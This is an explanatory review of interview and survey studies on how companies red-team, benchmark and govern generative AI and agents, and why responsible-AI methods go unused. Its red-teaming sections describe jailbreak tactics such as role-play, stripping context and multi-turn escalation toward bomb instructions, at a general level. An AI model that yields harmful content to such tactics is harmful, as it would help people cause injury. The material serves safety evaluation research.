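Deng and colleagues report that practitioners struggle to define "fair output" for generative models, for two reasons. First, a fairness measure needs a prediction, a right answer and a group for each person, but a chatbot's output is text, so a team has to decide what counts as an error before it can compare error rates. Second, the group is unclear, because a stereotype may harm the people it describes rather than the person who typed the prompt. Teams that build conversational agents also worry about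 harms such as emotional manipulation, which standard fairness libraries don't measure.

The number of possible inputs is also a problem. A vocabulary of 50,000 words allows 50,000²⁰, or about 10⁹⁴, prompts of 20 words. Nearly all of them are gibberish, but there are still far too many sensible ones to test, so the result depends heavily on which prompts a team picks.

Random sampling from real use would help, but it can miss rare failures. If *n* randomly chosen conversations contain no harmful reply, the 95% upper limit on the true rate is about 3/*n*. A team that checks 300 conversations and finds nothing can therefore rule out a rate much above 1%, but in a product with a million conversations a day, a 1% rate would mean 10,000 conversations with a harmful reply every day. Red teaming finds rare failures faster because testers look for them. But a successful attack shows only that a failure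 is possible, not how often users will run into it, and an unsuccessful exercise may just mean that nobody thought of the right prompt.

Researchers know much less about how companies red-team and evaluate the safety of generative models than about how they test classifiers. Deng and colleagues write that responsible-AI practice for generative AI "remains substantially under-studied", and they consider it unclear whether earlier findings about documentation, accountability and lack of expertise apply to it.

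### From choosing harms to fixing them

Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, interviewed 17 people in China who do red teaming or work closely with it. Ten worked at technology companies, five were university researchers, and two had combined university and government roles. More than half had less than a year's experience. In the process they described, the team typically decides which harms to look for, plans how to provoke them, runs the attacks and proposes fixes. Managers or clients then decide whether to act on the results.

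*Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 22 people about their own published work. Twelve had built datasets of red-teaming prompts, and ten had reused existing ones. Fifteen were PhD students and only three came from industry, although the researchers had invited 16 industry practitioners. The study is therefore better evidence of where test material comes from than of how companies test their products.

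#### Choosing the harms

Some of the red teamers in China didn't choose which harms to test for. One worked on a four-person team for a social media platform's bot, which writes comments under users' posts. Each member watched for a different set of banned keywords. An outside expert who tested a government chatbot received a list of 4,000 to 5,000 sensitive terms compiled by government agencies and internet-monitoring firms. The expert then wrote prompts to see whether the chatbot would produce any of them.

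A keyword list makes results easy to score, since the scorer only has to check whether a reply contains a listed term. But a chatbot could pass this check while giving dangerous medical advice in polite language. Few of the red teamers used research on users to decide what else to look for. When Ren and colleagues asked the red teamers whom they were trying to protect, the answers were vague and ranged from teenagers to "only consumers".

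Participants who reused datasets mostly adopted the dataset creators' definitions of harm. Two popular sources are AdvBench, a set of 500 adversarial prompts, and BeaverTails, which sorts malicious questions into 14 categories. Participants still made choices within these categories. One concentrated on illegal activities because they seemed more serious than fake news about celebrities. Another, who had built a dataset about stigmas from scratch, kept only the stigmas that seemed reasonable to the team and to people living in the United States.

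None of the 22 participants had worked with experts from outside computer science on red teaming. Such expertise matters most for technical harms. One participant pointed out that only a professional can judge whether a model's instructions for making poison gas are accurate.

#### Writing the attacks

Red teamers used tactics such as asking the model to play a role or removing the context from a request. One needed large amounts of convincing misinformation to feed into a system, and used ChatGPT to rewrite a few good examples in many ways. Of the 15 people in the main round of interviews, 11 had high hopes for tools that automate the whole red-teaming process but didn't rely on them. Participants complained that these tools were inaccurate or didn't fit the task.

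Researchers reuse published prompts partly so that they can compare their results with earlier work. However, participants found both AdvBench and BeaverTails repetitive. One said that most of the 100 or more harmful actions in BeaverTails were rewordings of the same few. Repetition distorts the most common measure, the attack success rate:

attack success rate = prompts that get a harmful reply / prompts tried

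Suppose a dataset has 100 prompts, of which 90 are rewordings of one request for bomb-making instructions and 10 are different harmful requests. A model that refuses the 90 and answers the other 10 has an attack success rate of only 10%, even though it failed on 10 of the 11 distinct requests.

The expert who tested the government chatbot was on a team whose manager told them to be imaginative and skip attacks already described online, on the assumption that the engineers would have fixed those. That assumption was risky, and the team could have checked it easily by trying the known attacks first.

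Most published datasets also lack attacks that take several messages. In the dataset study, 19 of the 22 participants worked only with single prompts. A model may refuse to explain how to build a bomb when someone asks directly, then provide the details over a series of innocent-looking questions. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues cite research in which some models were 71% more vulnerable after five turns. A product that passes a single-prompt test could therefore be much less safe in ordinary use, where people chat for longer.

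#### Judging the replies

It is often hard to tell whether an attack has worked. Some replies begin with a refusal but then answer the question. Others contain instructions that are fictional or wrong. If a model engages with 20 of 100 harmful requests but only five of its answers would help someone cause harm, the attack success rate is 20% or 5%, depending on the definition of success.

Differences in law and language also complicate safety evaluation. A researcher working abroad wasn't sure whether prompts about smoking cannabis were harmful, because the law there differed from the law in their home country. Another asked a model in English and in Chinese whether prolonged phone use affects eyesight. The English answer described damage as inevitable, while the Chinese one dismissed the concern.

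Evaluations can produce more text than people can read. One participant had helped run a competition that produced more than two million chats. Researchers therefore use language models as judges, but these can give the same prompt different scores on different runs. Eight of the 22 participants had people check at least some results, mostly without particular criteria for choosing the checkers. One participant used several automatic judges, which helps only if the judges make different mistakes.

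#### Getting flaws fixed

Eleven of the red teamers in China said testing began only after the software was built, and four said it sometimes came just before release. Fixes are expensive by then. One red teamer at an outside firm recalled that on the fifth day of a test, the boss hinted that the red team should let the blue team (the defenders) win to avoid trouble later.

Another outside red teamer tested AI software for weather prediction. The team got into the system through a back door and paused the sensors that supplied its data. The defenders couldn't fix this because the weakness lay in the system's architecture. Leaders were furious and ordered the team to stop the attacks. The red teamer had no fix to report, even though the finding had reached people with power over the product.

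Elsewhere, the same people looked for flaws and suggested how to fix them. This makes it quicker to act on a finding, but one participant said that red teamers who know how their colleagues trained a model tend to attack it in predictable ways. An engineer at an e-commerce company said it deliberately limited its safety work, aiming to be the "second least" compliant in its industry, which it thought would be enough to avoid regulators' attention.

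These accounts show several ways a finding can be left unaddressed, but Ren and colleagues didn't count how many findings led to fixes. The keyword lists also reflect Chinese regulation, so they may be less common elsewhere. Two university researchers said they report problems directly to regulators, and many of those in the dataset study publish their prompts. University researchers generally can't change a commercial model themselves, and sometimes they can't keep testing it. One participant's laboratory lost access to OpenAI's models because its red teaming broke the terms of use. The interviews in the dataset study covered how people create and evaluate datasets, so they provide little evidence about whether model developers act on the results.

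### Published tests and launch decisions

A company that doesn't want to write its own prompts can use published datasets, metrics and scoring tools. In *Understanding and Meeting Practitioner Needs When Measuring Representational Harms* (2025), Harvey, Sheng and colleagues asked 12 practitioners who evaluate systems based on language models why they don't use more of these instruments. The interviews took place between June and August 2024 and concerned representational harms such as stereotyping. Participants knew of many instruments, but at most two used any given one.

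Some datasets and benchmarks didn't measure what they were supposed to. One participant examined a dataset meant to measure gender bias in hate-speech detectors and found that many of the examples mentioned gender but didn't involve bias. Another said that every public benchmark their team used had a few rows that made no sense. Half of the participants were uncomfortable with using public benchmarks and datasets under any circumstances. Developers seldom disclose their models' training data, so a model may score well because it was trained on the test data.

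All 12 participants had rejected instruments that weren't specific enough to their product. A team that builds a workplace assistant, for example, needs to test it on things people would ask at work. Several participants also didn't know what to do with a score. One said "you end up with a number", and then somebody has to decide when that number is a problem. Hardly anyone had rejected an instrument because repeated measurements gave different results, even though this flaw is well documented in research. Harvey and colleagues suspect that participants ruled out most instruments for other reasons before repeatability became a concern.

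Practical constraints can also keep teams from using good evaluation tools. One participant's company had promised customers not to share their data, which made external tools hard to use. Another team couldn't use some datasets because of its employer's rules on data licensing, so it made its own versions. One company wanted a short list of perhaps 30 cases that must never fail, but nobody knew how to reduce a large benchmark to that. Others had no time to search for existing tests and found it quicker to write their own.

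Harvey and colleagues acknowledge that their 12 interviewees probably had more trouble with published instruments than most practitioners. The researchers emailed 73 practitioners they didn't know, which led to one interview. Many potential participants declined because of confidentiality agreements. The individual obstacles seem more reliable than the researchers' grouping of them, because *Gaps Between Research and Practice When Measuring Representational Harms* (2024), an earlier version of the paper, sorted the obstacles into four types, and the final version sorts them into two.

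#### Whether scores affect releases

For *More than Marketing?* (2024), Hardy, Reuel and colleagues interviewed 19 people in the United States in September 2024 about how they use benchmarks. Eight worked in product roles, eight in research and three in policy. People in all three groups used benchmarks to compare models. Hardy and colleagues conclude that a low score can block a model's release, but a high score isn't enough to justify it.

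The second half of that conclusion has better support than the first. One product scientist got "very nervous" when colleagues said that a benchmark showed a model was ready to launch. The same person described late nights trying to replace a version that had scored badly before a release, so low scores had consequences there. But a software developer had "never seen someone launch or not launch" because of a benchmark, and the person who called a very bad score a "hammer blow" to a project worked in research.

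Benchmarks are better at comparing models than at showing whether one is safe enough. Suppose an old model gives harmful replies to 4% of test prompts and a new one to 2%. The new model did better, but whether 2% is acceptable depends on how often real users send such prompts and how much damage the replies do, neither of which the benchmark measures.

Companies also define safety differently. The product scientist couldn't use public safety benchmarks because the employer's policy determined what counted as safe, so the team built internal ones. This helps explain why Stanford HAI's table of public safety benchmarks was mostly empty even though the companies in it run their own tests. Internal tests may suit the product better, but outsiders can't use them to compare companies.

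The studies by Ren, Alvarado Garcia, Harvey and Hardy had 70 participants in total. Probably about half worked in companies, and most of the others were students or academics.

### Teams that deploy agents

*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 306 people who build agents, conducted between April and November 2025. It concentrates on the 86 whose systems were in use or in a pilot phase, and also draws on interviews with the teams behind 20 such systems. All survey questions were optional, and only 31 people answered the one about evaluation. Of these, 74% relied on people to check the agent's output, 52% used a language model as a judge, and 42% used fixed rules. With so few answers, the 95% Wilson interval for human checking is about 57% to 86%, and this does not account for possible bias from who chose to respond.

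Fifteen of the 20 teams interviewed had no benchmark, meaning a fixed set of tasks with expected results. They relied on user feedback, monitoring and A/B tests, which give different users different versions and compare the results. The other five had built their own benchmarks. Some teams worked in fields with no public data, and others customised the agent so much for each client that a standard test wouldn't have fitted.

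Most of this evaluation concerns whether the agent does its job, so the 74% figure is not the share of teams that evaluate safety. When survey respondents ranked their priorities, 38% put technical performance first, 17% compliance and 3% governance. The teams in the interviews also put correctness before security. Someone who checks that an AI agent for insurance has found the right clause may not notice that it also looked up another customer's file.

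Teams mainly made agents safer by limiting what they could do. One agent diagnosed faults and wrote reports for engineers but couldn't change the live system. Others worked in a sandbox, an isolated copy where mistakes do no damage, or had only the access rights of the person using them. Of 60 survey respondents, 68% said their agent took at most about 10 steps before a person intervened. Teams chose these limits largely for reliability, but the limits also reduce the harm a prompt injection can do. Models can now work alone for much longer than in 2025, so the typical number of steps has probably risen.

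Human oversight works only if people look at what they approve, but *From Delegation to Action Approval* found that many developers approve coding agents' actions without close review. The IBM developers interviewed for *The Perils of Agency* were more likely to act on a risk when it threatened the agent's performance, its adoption by users, the safety of live systems or a client's needs. Developers could easily put off dealing with a harm to outsiders that affects none of these.

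Public documents show much less safety work than practitioners describe. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) examined what developers had published about 30 agents. Developers had published no internal safety test results for 25 of the agents and no information about third-party testing for 23. They had documented sandboxing or similar isolation for only nine. Companies may well do safety work they don't publish, so these figures show the minimum. But the teams that talked to Pan and colleagues were volunteers with working products, so their safeguards are probably better than average.

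People also recommend safeguards they don't use. In *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026), a study of security staff who work with language models, participants proposed fine-tuning (training an existing model further on a smaller dataset), but none had done it. One participant reported that employees had got around a company's AI policy by forwarding data to their private email accounts and using ChatGPT from there.

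### What only the model's developer can change

Most companies that build on generative AI are application developers, meaning they build a product around a model another company trained. In 14 of the 20 cases Pan and colleagues studied, the team used the model without further training. This limits what the team can do about a flaw.

| Change | Who can make it |
|---|---|
| Instructions in the prompt and documents the model can consult | Application developer |
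| Limits on tools, data access and number of steps | Application developer |
| Filters on what goes in and what comes out | Either |
| Fine-tuning | Model developer, or application developer if the model's licence or provider allows it |
| Original training data and training to refuse requests | Model developer |

Suppose a red team finds that a travel company's chatbot describes people from one country as thieves. The company can add a filter and tell the model not to generalise about nationalities. But the model still contains the association, and a differently worded question may bring it out.

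Filters also make mistakes. If 100 of 100,000 replies are harmful, a filter that blocks 90% of harmful replies and 1% of harmless ones will block 90 harmful replies and 999 harmless ones. Ten harmful replies still get through, and about 92% of the blocked replies are harmless.

Fine-tuning might work better, but it takes a lot of effort, and teams told Pan and colleagues that they would have to repeat it whenever the underlying model changed. Even without fine-tuning, some teams found that a newer model broke an agent they had adjusted to the old one, and one team kept old models running for this reason. An update could also break a safety instruction. A team would need to rerun the same safety tests after every update to detect this, but most of the 20 teams had no fixed test set of any kind.

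A model's developer could retrain the model to fix a problem but may not know that the problem exists. Deng and colleagues describe studies in which model developers lacked data on how people used the finished applications, while application developers knew little about how the model was designed. A company that wants to audit its system for bias may need personal data that another organisation holds. Few of the 161 studies in Deng and colleagues' review looked at this division of work between organisations, and few researchers have seen how frontier labs handle reports from the companies that use their models.

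The division may also affect which harms companies measure. Some practitioners Harvey and colleagues interviewed gave low priority to measuring harms they had no clear way to reduce. For an application developer, those probably include harms that only retraining the model can fix. The company closest to the users then has little reason to collect the evidence the model's developer would need.

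## How companies' incentives and structures keep methods out of use

A team may not use a method even when it knows the method, has the data for it and thinks it suits the product. People who promote responsible AI (RAI) inside companies are best placed to explain why, because they know the methods and see what happens when they ask colleagues to apply them. Because promoting RAI is their job, they are also likely to think it deserves more support.

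### Whose job it is

For *Where Responsible AI meets Reality*, Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2020) interviewed 26 responsible-AI practitioners at 19 organisations in late 2019. Eleven did their responsible-AI work as volunteers on top of their official jobs, and 14 worked alone rather than in a team. One said that the question "Whose job is this?" arose at their organisation whenever fairness came up.

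Volunteers also struggled to get credit for this work in their performance reviews. An engineer who spends one day a week looking for bias has less time to build the features her manager counts, and her manager can't count the harms she prevents because they never happen. Most interviewees said they lacked measures of their work's effect.

At some companies, volunteers investigated possible bias in models that were about to go into use, and only their results persuaded the company to set up a full-time team for this work.

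Deng and colleagues report in their review that companies have since created more RAI roles, but such a role doesn't bring authority over products. Between February and July 2023, Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer (2024) interviewed 26 people who worked on AI ethics at eight technology companies for *Minimum Viable Ethics*. One of them had been on a team with its own product managers, engineers and designers but no product, so its members had to search the company for products to work on.

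Several interviewees accepted this arrangement. They saw their job as supplying accurate information and thought the product team should decide, because it also had to consider cost and the benefits to users. This division of labour is reasonable, but it means the people who look for harms can't insist that anyone fix them. When Rakova and colleagues presented their early findings at a machine-learning conference, participants in the workshop there recommended giving people at several levels of a company veto power.

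### The launch date

One applied scientist told Ahlawat and colleagues about joining a major product launch three months before the release and being instructed, "It doesn't matter what you find or what you think. Do your best." The company had well-defined AI ethics guidelines and release procedures.

Product teams at these companies typically planned in periods of two weeks to three months. If the right way to fix a biased model is to spend five months collecting new data, the work won't fit into one period, so the team can postpone it every quarter without ever deciding against it. A filter that takes a week would fit, and one interviewee guessed that product teams would choose such "band-aid" solutions nine times out of 10 if nobody who worked on RAI was involved. Another described a company that introduced a list of blocked words before public demonstrations and found that the list broke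 some of its other systems.

Late consultation makes the problem worse. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) draws on interviews with 25 people, 21 of whom had worked on or studied responsible AI. Interviewees said that product teams often came to them after a model was trained, when any major suggestion would cause a delay. They had better experiences when teams consulted them while still deciding what to build.

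The pressure starts in research, before there is a product. Deng, Barocas and Wortman Vaughan (2024) interviewed 25 company researchers for *Supporting Industry Computing Researchers in Assessing, Articulating, and Addressing the Potential Negative Societal Impact*. Four factors affected whether these researchers considered the possible harms of their work, including a culture that put innovation and speed first and a lack of systems to support such assessments.

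A fixed launch date affects fixing problems more than measuring them. The people Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed had much more control over measurement, because it disrupts nobody's plans. One company built a fairness metric into the platform it used to compare versions of its products, so teams got the results without doing anything. A participant commented that getting the metric included was different from "having people take action on it".

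### Who takes the risk

Because responsible-AI staff lack authority, they have to persuade their colleagues. Ali and colleagues call them "ethics entrepreneurs" because they try to establish a new practice through personal contacts and diplomacy. Most coworkers were friendly to them, but one interviewee still avoided the words "fairness" and "ethics" and told product teams she was there to help them make a better product.

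Frequent reorganisations undid some of this work. An intern who tried to measure a social platform's harms had three bosses in three months and couldn't find out which projects others had already attempted. Someone who has spent half a year winning a product manager's trust has to start again when that manager moves.

Promotion at these companies depended largely on launches and on figures such as revenue or monthly users. If an employee's warning delays a launch, the delay is visible and everyone knows who caused it. If the warning was right and the harm is prevented, nobody can be sure it would have happened. If the employee says nothing and the harm does happen, many people share the blame. Keeping quiet can therefore be the safer choice, even for someone who believes the warning is justified.

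One man who had started his company's AI ethics work left because he expected to find a serious problem just before or after a launch and have to blow the whistle without protection. Several interviewees thought the risk was greater for people from marginalised groups, who also felt more obliged to speak up. These accounts are evidence that responsible-AI staff feared consequences, but not of how often companies punish anyone. The fear alone could keep staff silent. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people to get their 25 interviews, and many declined because of confidentiality agreements or legal advice.

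People with more power may not see a need to use it. Ali and colleagues also interviewed a director at a large technology company who had never consulted its fairness team. He said the company was well managed and ethical problems rarely surfaced, although academics had repeatedly criticised his part of the business for racially biased algorithms. Power also varies within development teams. *Beyond the principle-practice gap* reports, citing a 2024 study by Widder and colleagues, that the "license to critique" is unevenly distributed among team members.

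### What a checklist can change

A checklist could help with several of these problems, since it can list the tasks, put them in the schedule and give people who raise concerns something official to point to. In *Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI*, Madaio, Stark and colleagues (2020) developed one with 48 practitioners from 12 technology companies. They began with 14 interviews about how practitioners handled fairness and what they wanted from a checklist. Meanwhile, they drafted a version with six stages, from first idea to released product, each with six to 14 items.

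Participants in 27 workshops suggested changes to a fairness checklist and discussed how it might work in their companies. In the first eight workshops, they also marked which items would be easy or difficult for them to carry out. The researchers found that fairness work was mostly improvised and depended on committed individuals. Practitioners thought a checklist could support those individuals, but only if it fitted the way their team already worked and the company's culture supported it. A checklist could therefore make existing support more effective, but probably couldn't replace it.

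Aviation has had similar problems with checklists. Aircraft manufacturers wrote checklists that airlines seldom adapted to their own procedures. Pilots skipped items they thought another check had covered, or ran several together, and sometimes missed critical actions. After a series of crashes in the 1980s, researchers concluded that the checklists were only the "outer shell" of the problem. Madaio and colleagues point out that a pilot's checklist is a reminder of known steps, whereas nobody can list every fairness problem in advance. They think a closer model is structural engineering, where checklists make sure that the right people have met and discussed the risks.

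Four years later, Madaio, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Tinker, Tailor, Configure, Customize*, asked 13 practitioners from seven organisations how they would adapt the same checklist to their own work. One item calls for testing with "diverse stakeholders", so somebody has to decide who they are for a translation app or a hospital model, find them, and get the time approved. The checklist was meant to make responsibilities clear, but the researchers found that it was unclear who should be responsible for adapting it, and that colleagues and employers undervalue this work. Discussing how to adapt the checklist could still help a team agree on what it meant by fairness.

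Deng and colleagues read too much into the 2024 study when they describe it as a notable shift from earlier findings that practitioners rarely made fairness checklists part of their daily work. Only three of the 13 participants had used this checklist before, and the researchers had sought out people with experience of fairness work.

### Start-ups and supply chains

These accounts come mainly from large companies. The smallest company in the study by Ahlawat and colleagues had about 300 employees, and the smallest in the study by Ali and colleagues about 6,000. Accounts of companies ignoring their fairness teams don't apply to a start-up of 15 people, which has no such team.

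The problem at a start-up is more likely to be money. Deng and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Crockett and colleagues in which people at small businesses and start-ups recognised the importance of checking their models for bias but had little room to do it under the pressure to survive. If a start-up has enough money for six months, an audit that delays its first sale by a month uses up a sixth of the time it has left. A large company can keep selling its other products during such a delay. But a start-up's founder can postpone a launch without asking anyone, so some of the obstacles at large companies may be smaller at start-ups. None of these studies compares start-ups with large companies directly.

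When several companies contribute to one system, they may all know about a test that none of them has the data to run. Suppose a software vendor's model scores job applicants, employers find out which of those they hired do the job well, and a job board records applicants' sex. A test for equalised odds needs all three kinds of information. The vendor has only the scores, and privacy law or contracts may prevent the others from sharing the rest, so each company could truthfully tell an interviewer that it lacks the data.

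Cobbe and colleagues (2023), whose work Deng and colleagues discuss, use the term "accountability horizon" for the way a company loses sight of decisions made further up such a chain. The workers who label training data are often beyond that horizon. They usually work for a contractor, and when they notice bias in the labelling instructions, they have few ways to tell the company that trains the model.

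Customers can sometimes push their suppliers to do responsible-AI work. In two recent studies in the review, work on explanations gained support within companies once customers had visibly asked for it. Suppliers can also make demands of their customers. One practitioner asked Rakova and colleagues whether the company should work with customers who wouldn't agree to assess the risks of how they used its models.

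### What the counts of barriers mean

Of the 161 papers that Deng and colleagues cover, more than 120 report that RAI work has low priority. More than 120 also report that practitioners lack the knowledge or training for it, and more than 100 report that the available guidance and tools are too abstract to apply.

None of these figures is a rate among companies, because a paper counts once whether one interviewee mentioned the problem or all of them did. Suppose only 5% of practitioners would complain about low priority, each study interviewed 27 of them at random, and a paper reported the complaint if anyone made it. The chance that a given paper reports it would be 1 − 0.95²⁷, or about 75%, so we would expect about 121 of the 161 papers to report it. The count of papers alone therefore can't show whether 5% of practitioners would make the complaint or most of them would. The true share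 is probably much higher than 5%, because many of these papers describe the problem as widespread among the people they interviewed.

The counts also don't show which problem matters most, because they overlap. If at least 121 of the 161 papers report low priority and at least 121 report missing knowledge, then at least 81 (121 + 121 − 161), about half, report both. Researchers who ask people what makes their work difficult usually hear several answers.

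### Three explanations

The three counts correspond to three explanations of why companies leave methods unused: the method doesn't fit the product, people lack the knowledge, or the company doesn't reward the work. Each explanation implies a different outcome if something changed.

| Main cause | Better tools | Training | A rule that requires the method |
|---|---|---|---|
| The method doesn't fit | Use rises | Little change | Teams run it but learn little from it |
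| People lack knowledge | Use rises if the tools require less knowledge | Use rises | Teams run it but often misuse it |
| The company doesn't reward the work | Little change, unless the tools save a lot of time | Little change | Use rises, provided someone checks |

**Better tools.** The fairness metric on the testing platform comes close to a test of this prediction. Teams got the measurement with almost no effort, so they used it routinely, but getting them to act on it was a separate problem. This suggests that convenience can get teams to adopt a measurement, but incentives have more influence on whether they act on the results. The metric may also have fitted some products badly, in which case teams were right to ignore it.

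Deng and colleagues found 19 papers that proposed tools for particular products, industries or stages of development. For example, researchers worked with 10 practitioners to design Farsight, which helps people think of possible harms while they are still trying out prompts for a language model. Practitioners often like tools they helped design, but finding out whether a company still uses one a year later takes a longer study, and Deng and colleagues call for more of these.

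Poor incentives can also cause poor fit. Most general-purpose methods need some adaptation, but Madaio and colleagues found that companies don't treat adaptation as real work. A data scientist may find a checklist too abstract because nobody gave her two weeks to make it specific.

**Training.** The best evidence for the second explanation, that practitioners lack training, comes from studies covered earlier. Newcomers compared fairness measures after a tutorial by Balayn and colleagues, and data scientists looked harder for harms after reading stories Nahar and colleagues gave them. Deng and colleagues also cite several surveys in which practitioners named lack of knowledge or training as their main obstacle. They may have answered this way partly out of tact, since it is easier to say that people need training than that one's employer doesn't care.

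The responsible-AI staff in the studies by Rakova, Ali and Ahlawat had the knowledge but still often failed to change products, so knowledge alone isn't enough. But these staff mostly lacked authority. Training might do more for a product manager, who can move a deadline, though none of the three studies tested that. Training probably affects whether a team starts using a method more than whether the team acts on an inconvenient result.

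If the third explanation is right, a rule should work where tools and training have failed, and several studies support this. Ahlawat and colleagues found that legal requirements were the most effective argument for changing what product teams did. One interviewee said that if a single lawyer called something a legal requirement, this would "override any amount of executive disgruntlement". Another, who worked mainly on fairness, said there was "virtually no way" to get such work done if it clearly harmed the product and there was no near-term legal risk.

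However, Deng and colleagues also discuss studies of finance, human resources and health care, where privacy and anti-discrimination laws already apply. Organisations in these fields often formally required fairness testing but rarely provided systematic support or staff with the necessary expertise, and the testing remained improvised. This fits the second explanation better, and suggests that a rule works best when a company also pays for the skills to follow it.

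The third explanation is also limited because better incentives wouldn't resolve some disagreements between professions about what counts as a problem. *Beyond the principle-practice gap* reports interviews with 14 people, conducted between October 2025 and February 2026, about AI systems for fighting human trafficking, a field whose whole purpose is to prevent harm. The interviewees were often sincerely committed to ethical goals, yet some of their concerns never reached the design. The paper argues that this happens because professions differ in what they recognise as a problem. For example, phrases in escort advertisements that software treats as signs of trafficking also appear in the advertisements of consenting sex workers. An investigator might see such a phrase as a lead, while a support worker might see a risk of putting innocent people under surveillance.

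Nobody has tested the three explanations against each other by changing one factor at a time. Tools, training, responsible-AI jobs and regulation have all increased since 2019, so any of the three explanations could account for the growth in use that Deng and colleagues report.

### Regulation as a lever

Deng and colleagues report that the prospect of regulation, such as the EU's AI Act, often led companies to write internal policies, fund RAI work and create positions. That prospect gives RAI staff an argument that doesn't depend on anyone's ethical views, and it works especially well in companies with an established legal department.

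This argument also narrows the work to problems that create legal risk, make the product worse for many users or have already caused a scandal. Ahlawat and colleagues call the result "minimum viable ethics", after the software term for the most basic version of a product that a company can release. One interviewee had worked on explaining models to users until the team switched to legal compliance, and felt that the team now served the company rather than its users. Another wanted to promote local civic content, but the product team was reluctant because it made up so little of the platform's content.

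A company can also satisfy a vague law with procedures that change very little. Ahlawat and colleagues apply the sociologist Lauren Edelman's theory of *legal endogeneity*, which holds that the organisations a law regulates help to determine what it means. Edelman studied laws against workplace discrimination, which didn't specify exactly what employers had to do, so employers created their own policies and offices. Ari Waldman describes a similar process in privacy law. Judges first mention such procedures, then treat them as relevant to whether a company has complied, and finally may accept them as compliance. The EU's GDPR, for example, allows companies to process personal data if they have a "legitimate interest", but gives little guidance on what counts as one, so companies' lawyers have a lot of freedom to interpret it.

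### Adoption on paper

Organisational researchers call a separation between formal policy and daily work *decoupling*. Ali and colleagues distinguish two forms. In policy–practice decoupling, people don't follow the policy. For example, a bank might require a bias test for every lending model, but half the models never get one. In means–ends decoupling, people follow the policy, but it has little effect on its goal. The same bank would be doing this if it tested every model, filed the results and released the models unchanged.

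Means–ends decoupling is harder to find by asking people. Everyone at the second bank could truthfully say that the test is required before release, and being required is the highest of the four levels of use. Ali and colleagues also cite a survey in which 80% of people who audit algorithms said they had made recommendations that were never implemented. An auditor with one rejected suggestion among 50 would count toward that 80%, so the figure isn't the share of recommendations that clients ignored. But it does show that a completed audit is weak evidence that the product changed.

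Formal procedures can still be worth having, because one that starts as a formality can gain influence later. Some of the release reviews that Ahlawat and colleagues heard about began as optional, with RAI staff asking each team to take part, and became compulsory once senior managers supported them. Teams that expected a review then had to consider possible harms beforehand. At some companies, senior leaders read the documents closely enough to ask whether a team had picked only its most flattering data. However, these accounts come from the people who run the reviews, who have reason to think well of them.

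Ahlawat and colleagues suggest checking whether a fairness metric affects a company's decisions by counting how often the company approves a change that exceeds the metric's limit. Suppose two companies each run the metric on 500 product changes a year, and it flags 20 at each company. The first company releases 18 of the 20 unchanged, while the second releases four unchanged and fixes the rest. Some of the 18 may have been false alarms, so the first company would need to give its reasons for releasing them. But a survey that covered only whether the metric was compulsory would record the same result for both companies.

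## How closely practitioners' reports match what they do

Few researchers have compared what practitioners report about these methods with a record of the same work. The most careful comparisons come from ordinary software development, where a code editor can log what people do. These comparisons show that developers can be badly wrong about their own work.

### Sources of error

A data scientist who tells a researcher that her company tests its models for bias could be wrong without meaning to mislead anyone.

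Practitioners may misremember what they did. A test from 18 months ago can feel recent enough to count as current practice. People also rarely count how often they do a routine task. They estimate from how a normal month is supposed to go, which leaves out the months when a deadline kept them from doing it.

A practitioner who says she tests for bias may mean that she looks quickly at a few odd predictions, while the researcher may have in mind a comparison of error rates before every release. Researchers can avoid some of this confusion by asking about a specific activity and period, such as "In the past three months, has your team compared this model's error rates between groups of people?"

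She may not know what other teams do. If the company has 20 modelling teams, five of which test for bias, and she knows the work of four teams chosen at random, the chance that none of those four tests for bias is 15/20 × 14/19 × 13/18 × 12/17, or about 28%. Employees in that position would honestly say that, as far as they know, nobody at the company tests for bias. The senior executives in the survey by Reuel and colleagues had a harder task, because each answered for a whole large organisation.

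A practitioner may also describe the company's policy instead of its practice. This is an easy mistake when the two are decoupled, because companies announce their policies but not the tests they skip. Deng and colleagues cite two surveys from 2024, by Akbar and colleagues and by Bughin, in which respondents broadly agreed that their companies had responsible-AI policies and guidelines. Those responses are good evidence that the policies exist, but much weaker evidence of how people act on them.

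Practitioners' answers may also reflect social desirability bias, the tendency to give answers that make oneself or one's employer look good. In a 2022 survey by Jakesch and colleagues, also in the review, AI practitioners tended to put fairness ahead of performance. This is hard to reconcile with the many papers that describe RAI work as a low priority. Some respondents may have given the answer they thought they should, but the mismatch doesn't prove this, because others may sincerely care more about fairness than their employers allow them to show.

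People also under-report what they do. Some practitioners in the studies by Balayn and Bieringer did relevant work but didn't connect it with the researchers' terms, so they might say no to a question that used those terms. Companies can also have a reason to under-report, because a company that admits to testing for bias may have to explain what it found.

Over-reporting and under-reporting can cancel out in a survey's total even though the survey misidentifies who uses a method. Suppose 60 of 200 respondents use a method, but 20 of them say no because they don't recognise its name, while 20 of the 140 non-users say yes. The survey reports the correct total of 60 users, but a third of them don't use the method. A researcher who then studied what these users have in common would include 20 non-users and miss 20 actual users.

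### Time spent on testing

The largest comparison is by Beller, Gousios and colleagues (2019), in *Developer Testing in the IDE*. Over two and a half years, they monitored 2,443 programmers in industry and open-source projects through a plug-in the programmers had installed in their code editors. The plug-in logged their activity, including when they read, changed or ran a test (code that checks whether other code works). Most of the programmers used a version that also asked them, when they registered a project, how they tested it and what share of their time they spent on testing.

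On average, the developers estimated that they spent 49% of their time on tests. The measured average was 28% per project, so they overestimated by a factor of 1.75.

But the 49% doesn't fit the paper's own breakdown. Users of the Eclipse editor estimated 44% on average, IntelliJ users 36% and Android Studio users 27%. An average of these can't exceed 44%, so the 49% is either a mistake or includes projects that the breakdown leaves out. Most of the projects in the comparison used Eclipse, where the measured share was 27%, so the true overestimate is probably closer to a factor of about 1.6, which is still large.

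The direction of the error also varied. Android Studio users estimated 27% and spent 51%, although this result rests on only 20 projects. IntelliJ users' estimates were only about two percentage points too low on average. Individual estimates ranged from roughly 40 points too low to 50 points too high, so a survey's average can be accurate even when individual answers are far off.

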